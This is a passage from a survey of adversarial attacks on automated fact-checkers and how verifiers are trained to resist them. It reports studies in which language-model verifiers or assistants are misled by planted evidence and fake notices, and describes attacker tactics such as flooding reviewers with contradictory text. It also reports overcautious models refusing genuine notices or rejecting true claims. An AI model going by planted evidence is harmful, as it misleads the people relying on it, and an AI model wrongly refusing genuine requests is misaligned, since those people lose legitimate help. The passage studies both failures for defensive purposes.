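Rereading the same passages is much less useful, since people also struggled with fabricated evidence in Wan and colleagues' study and with conflicting evidence in Ge and colleagues' study. The system's verdict may also sway reviewers. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-checks written by a language model sometimes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Reviewers should probably see the evidence, grouped by origin, before the verdict.

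People can't review every claim, so the system has to choose which ones to send them. A narrow vote is an obvious reason to send a claim for review, but this test misses the worst attacks, in which planted passages win by a wide margin. Other warning signs are a verdict that depends on one origin, on very new pages or on websites the system has never used before. Reviewing a random sample of confident verdicts would catch some of the remaining attacks. Attackers could respond by planting just enough contradictory text to send thousands of harmless claims to the reviewers. The tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and SecureCollaRAG had no human reviewers, so they don't show how well a team would cope with that.

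## Training verifiers against misleading claims and evidence

Filters and voting leave the verifier unchanged, but developers can also train it to resist misleading text. Training can create weaknesses too, because a verifier learns whatever patterns predict the labels in its training data, including patterns unrelated to the evidence.

### What "did not" gives away

FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by negating it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) counted how often phrases appeared with each label. The label was "refuted" for 83% of training claims containing "did not", 88% of those containing "failed to" and 90% of those containing "yet to".

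A verifier can guess many verdicts correctly without reading any evidence. When Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, it reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same answer. A similar model in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reached 79% when the claims were limited to supported and refuted ones.

A verifier that relies on the phrase "failed to" as a shortcut can't account for changes in the facts. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019, but the verifier would give the same verdict before and after her win.

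To measure the problem, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim–evidence pairs from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each. Combining them gives sets of four pairs, such as this one (with the evidence slightly reworded):

| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was a Lakers point guard for 13 seasons. | refuted |
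| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | His only team was the Giants. | supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was a Lakers point guard for 13 seasons. | supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | His only team was the Giants. | refuted |

Each claim in the symmetric set appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a program that reads only the claims can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the symmetric ones. Among older classifiers, NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7% and ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%.

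Some of that loss may instead occur because much of the new evidence is untrue. A verifier with stored knowledge of Johnson's career might reject the sentence about the Giants for that reason. This counts as an error on the symmetric test, because a verifier is supposed to judge by the evidence. But relying on stored knowledge would also protect the verifier from a planted sentence, so a perfect score on the test doesn't show that it can resist poisoned evidence.

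### Removing the shortcut

The remedies in this part date from the BERT era and their gains are now only of historical interest, but the ideas behind them still apply to any verifier that learns from labelled claims.

Schuster and colleagues *reweighted* the training examples. Each example *i* gets an extra weight *α*ᵢ, and training minimises

$$\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L_i$$

where *L*ᵢ is the verifier's error on that example. The weights are larger for claims that contain a giveaway phrase but have a different label from the usual one. After reweighting, "refuted" had only 35% of the total weight among claims with "did not", close to the third one would expect with three labels. If that phrase were the only concern and 83 of 100 such claims were refuted, each of the other 17 would have to count about nine times as much as a refuted one.

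*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a claim-only model to train the verifier. Its *product of experts* method multiplies the verifier's probabilities by those of the claim-only model and corrects the verifier only for the error in the combined prediction. Suppose that the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 90% and "supported" 10%, while the verifier is undecided. The combined prediction is also 90% to 10%. The correction is therefore nine times as large when "supported" is the correct label as when "refuted" is, so the verifier learns mostly from claims whose wording is misleading.

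CLEVER, a method from 2023, makes its correction after training. According to *Causal Walk* (2024), it subtracts the output of a claim-only model from the output of a model that sees both claim and evidence. For the claim that Johnson did not play for the Lakers, with the evidence about the Giants, the full model might give "refuted" a score of 3 and "supported" 2. If the claim-only model gives them 2.5 and 0.5, subtraction leaves 0.5 and 1.5, and the verdict changes to "supported". (These scores are invented.)

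Another approach is to change the training data. CrossAug (2021) uses a neural network to write a contradictory version of a claim, then changes the matching words in the evidence. From "Tim Roth is an English actor" it might produce a claim and evidence that both call him American, much like the pairs Schuster and colleagues wrote by hand. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) takes its contrasting examples from real Wikipedia edits, using the sentence before and after a fact changed. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on adversarial tests by 10%.

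The table compares three of the methods, all applied to BERT. The product-of-experts scores come from *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) and the CrossAug scores from *IBADR* (2023).

| Training | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified, Schuster and colleagues | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Unmodified, product-of-experts study | 86.0% | 56.5% |
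| Product of experts | 84.5% | 66.3% |
| CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% |

*Learning from others' mistakes* also trained its own unmodified BERT, which scored 55.1% on the symmetric test. The baselines differ by about as much as reweighting gained, so only the gains from the other two methods are clearly larger than that difference. Liu and colleagues report that CLEVER scored at least 5.85 points higher than CrossAug and the product-of-experts variants. Reweighting and product of experts both lost about 1.5 points on ordinary FEVER, where the shortcut still works.

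### Noticing that evidence is missing

A verifier can also go wrong by giving a firm verdict when the decisive detail is absent. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* by deleting sentences or optional phrases from evidence that had led three classifiers to the correct verdict. One false claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence gives the year as 1935, and without that year it no longer settles the claim.

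Human annotators judged 3,000 of the shortened texts. In 1,000 of these, all three classifiers had labelled the remaining evidence sufficient, and the annotators disagreed in 430 cases. In another 1,000, all three had labelled it insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972 cases. The classifiers detected 63% of missing dates but only 21% of missing adverbial phrases.

For training, Atanasova and colleagues made three new versions of the evidence for a claim. The first lacked an important detail, according to the other two classifiers. The second added a sentence from the same document, chosen because it shared many words with the claim, and kept the original label. The third contained only that added sentence. In FEVER, the versions without enough evidence got the label "not enough information".

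Adding these examples raised BERT's macro-F1 at recognising whether evidence was sufficient from 58.15 to 74.98 on HoVer, a dataset of claims that need several pieces of evidence, and by 7.7 points on FEVER. Ordinary verdicts also improved slightly, by 1.1 points on HoVer and 0.7 on FEVER. However, the same deletion procedure produced both the training and test texts, so the classifiers were tested on the kind of attack they had trained on.

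The training should help against attacks that hide evidence. It also teaches a verifier that sharing words with a claim isn't enough to make a sentence evidence for it, so it might have helped KGAT, which accepted an invented sentence about "Stefan Blur" as evidence about Damon Albarn. The training offers little protection against a planted article that states the wrong year, since nothing is missing from that article.

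### Claims that need several steps

Some claims are hard to verify because no single passage contains all the evidence needed. To check that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967, a system must find out that the band is Pink Floyd and then that it formed in 1965. A search for the words of the claim may return only the album's page.

Liu and colleagues describe two remedies. Hidey and colleagues' 2020 system re-ranks the candidate documents and chooses the evidence and the verdict together. AdMIRaL, from 2022, searches in steps and stops when it can build a logical proof from the evidence it has found. But following a chain of pages gives an attacker another way to mislead the system. If a planted page credits an album to the wrong band, the system then looks up that band's founding date.

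Hidey and colleagues also added a separate component for reasoning about dates. If a claim says something happened "4 years before 2005", such a component can calculate the year, 2001, and compare it with the evidence, so the neural network doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

### Thirteen of 53 attacks

In September 2025 Liu and colleagues counted matching defences for 13 of the 53 attacks they had catalogued. These were ten of the 38 attacks on claims, two of the 13 attacks on evidence, and the symmetric test, which the survey counts as an attack.

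An attack counts as covered if someone tested a defence against it, even if the defence solved only part of the problem. Hidey and colleagues' system covers seven of the ten claim attacks, including one that combines several steps with reasoning about time, which the survey elsewhere lists as unsolved. The other three count as covered because of CLEVER, which improved BERT's accuracy on the altered claims by about ten points, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't tackle those attacks directly.

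The survey lists defences against two evidence attacks, neither of which uses false text. One removes details, and the other adds search results that share words with the claim but neither support nor refute it. The survey lists no defence against the fabricated articles of Du and colleagues or the rewritten sentences of Abdelnabi and Fritz.

In other ways, the count makes defences look scarcer than they are. It gives a minor typo attack the same weight as a planted news report, and it covers only defences built for fact-checking. It lists no defence against Fact2Fiction, for example, although a clustering filter from question-answering research cut that attack's success rate considerably. The count also predates work such as Qazi and colleagues' GLAD filter. The count is therefore better evidence of where researchers have done little work than of how many attacks would succeed today.

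### Training against generated attacks

Very few published studies seem to train a language-model fact-checker on adversarial claims or poisoned evidence and then measure its resistance. Wei and colleagues say there is comparatively little research on language models as the vulnerable part of these systems.

Ordinary training on fact-checking data doesn't solve the problem. When Leite and colleagues gave Llama 3 persuasively reworded FEVER claims with the correct evidence, its accuracy was 76.1% after training on FEVER and 77.1% without that training. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from FEVER's giveaway phrases, so removing them might not help much against persuasive wording.

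Training methods for related tasks come closer to preparing verifiers for misleading evidence. *RbFT* (2025) trains question-answering models on irrelevant documents and on falsified ones, in which a small language model has replaced every mention of the correct answer with a wrong one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, treats this kind of training as a standard class of defence for systems that answer from retrieved text. Unlike *RbFT*, *Veri-R1* (2025) trains language models to check claims, and it rewards them for finding the right evidence as well as the right label. That should discourage guessing from the claim alone, but the method wasn't designed with an attacker in mind.

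*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector of fake news articles against a generator that adapts to it. The generator, a small language model, rewrites real news and changes some of the facts. In one example, it changes the cause of an explosion from not yet known to a faulty gas line. The detector is a DeBERTa classifier that compares each article with three retrieved ones. After each of five rounds, the generator receives written feedback on what gave its articles away, and the detector trains on the new fakes and an equal number of real articles.

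The table shows the chance that the detector rates a random real article as more credible than a random fake one, averaged over three generators. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Main benchmark | Fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large batch of fakes | 67.7% | 63.2% |
| Five batches from a generator that doesn't adapt | 69.9% | 64.5% |
| Five batches from an adapting generator | 75.0% | 69.4% |

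The adapting generator raised scores by about five points on both tests. GPT-5.3 Instant was not used in training, so the gain carries over to an unseen attacker, although every method scored lower against it. The fakes in the main benchmark came from an earlier dataset, so neither test measures accuracy against the generators used in training.

Against GPT-5.3 Instant, adaptive training beat training on a single batch by six points when the detector could retrieve related articles and by two when it couldn't. Adaptive training therefore seems to have taught the detector to use evidence as well as to recognise a style. But retrieval didn't help when the retrieved articles had little in common with the article being tested, so the detector would probably do poorly in a data void. Ma and colleagues also retrieved articles from a collection of genuine news and didn't repeat the training to see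 how much the results vary.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, fine-tuned two language models for a different task. The models act as assistants that receive notices about payments, passwords or schedules and can carry out what the notices ask. They were trained on 249 invented false notices, which they should refuse to act on, and 249 genuine ones. They were then tested on 204 attacks that were not in the training data, adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages. In some tests the assistant first had to rate how credible the notice was.

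| Model | Rates credibility first | Acted on false notices, before → after | Acted correctly on genuine notices, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | no | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

These gains are all on unseen attacks, and some are large. They depend heavily on whether the assistant has to rate the notice first, and without that step Llama's improvement varied widely between training runs. Models that Kanaan and colleagues trained only on genuine notices acted on 97% to 99% of the false ones, more than before training. Training a verifier only on honest evidence may similarly make it more likely to accept misleading evidence.

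### Too much suspicion

With the rating step, the fine-tuned Gemma failed to act correctly on about one in six genuine notices. A fact-checker with the same fault would reject true claims or genuine evidence. A warning in the prompt can also have this effect. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about misinformation, it acted on 7% of false notices instead of 29%, but it acted correctly on only 48% of genuine ones, down from 89%.

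Automatically labelled training data can make a verifier too suspicious. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector to recognise claims that a document doesn't support. The claims come from a generator that improves along with the detector, and the method labels all of them as unsupported. But the generator can accidentally write an accurate claim, as GPT-4.1 did when it "attacked" a claim about *Danger UXB* by correcting it. The detector then gets no reward for calling that claim accurate.

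Verifiers trained on examples written by reasoning models can pick up another bias. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) found that these models run many separate checks on a news item and tend to call it fake if it fails any one. If each check wrongly rejects a true item 5% of the time, and the checks err independently, ten checks will reject about 40% of true items.

Overall accuracy can hide a verifier's tendency to reject true claims. In *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests reasoning about cause and effect, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of invalid claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 90%. A fact-checker with Haiku's two rates would score 80% overall on the 305 refuted and 122 supported claims in AVeriTeC's development set, as would one that judged 80% of each kind correctly. Researchers testing adversarial training therefore need to report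 accuracy on true claims separately, which is missing from the scores for RADAR.

An attacker can also exploit excessive suspicion. In Leite and colleagues' tests, persuasive rewording was already much better at getting true claims rejected than at getting false ones accepted. A verifier that learned to treat emotive or boastful wording as a sign of falsehood would make it even easier to discredit accurate reports. As with the symmetric pairs, training data could avoid this by using each persuasion technique equally often in true and false claims, so that the technique doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.
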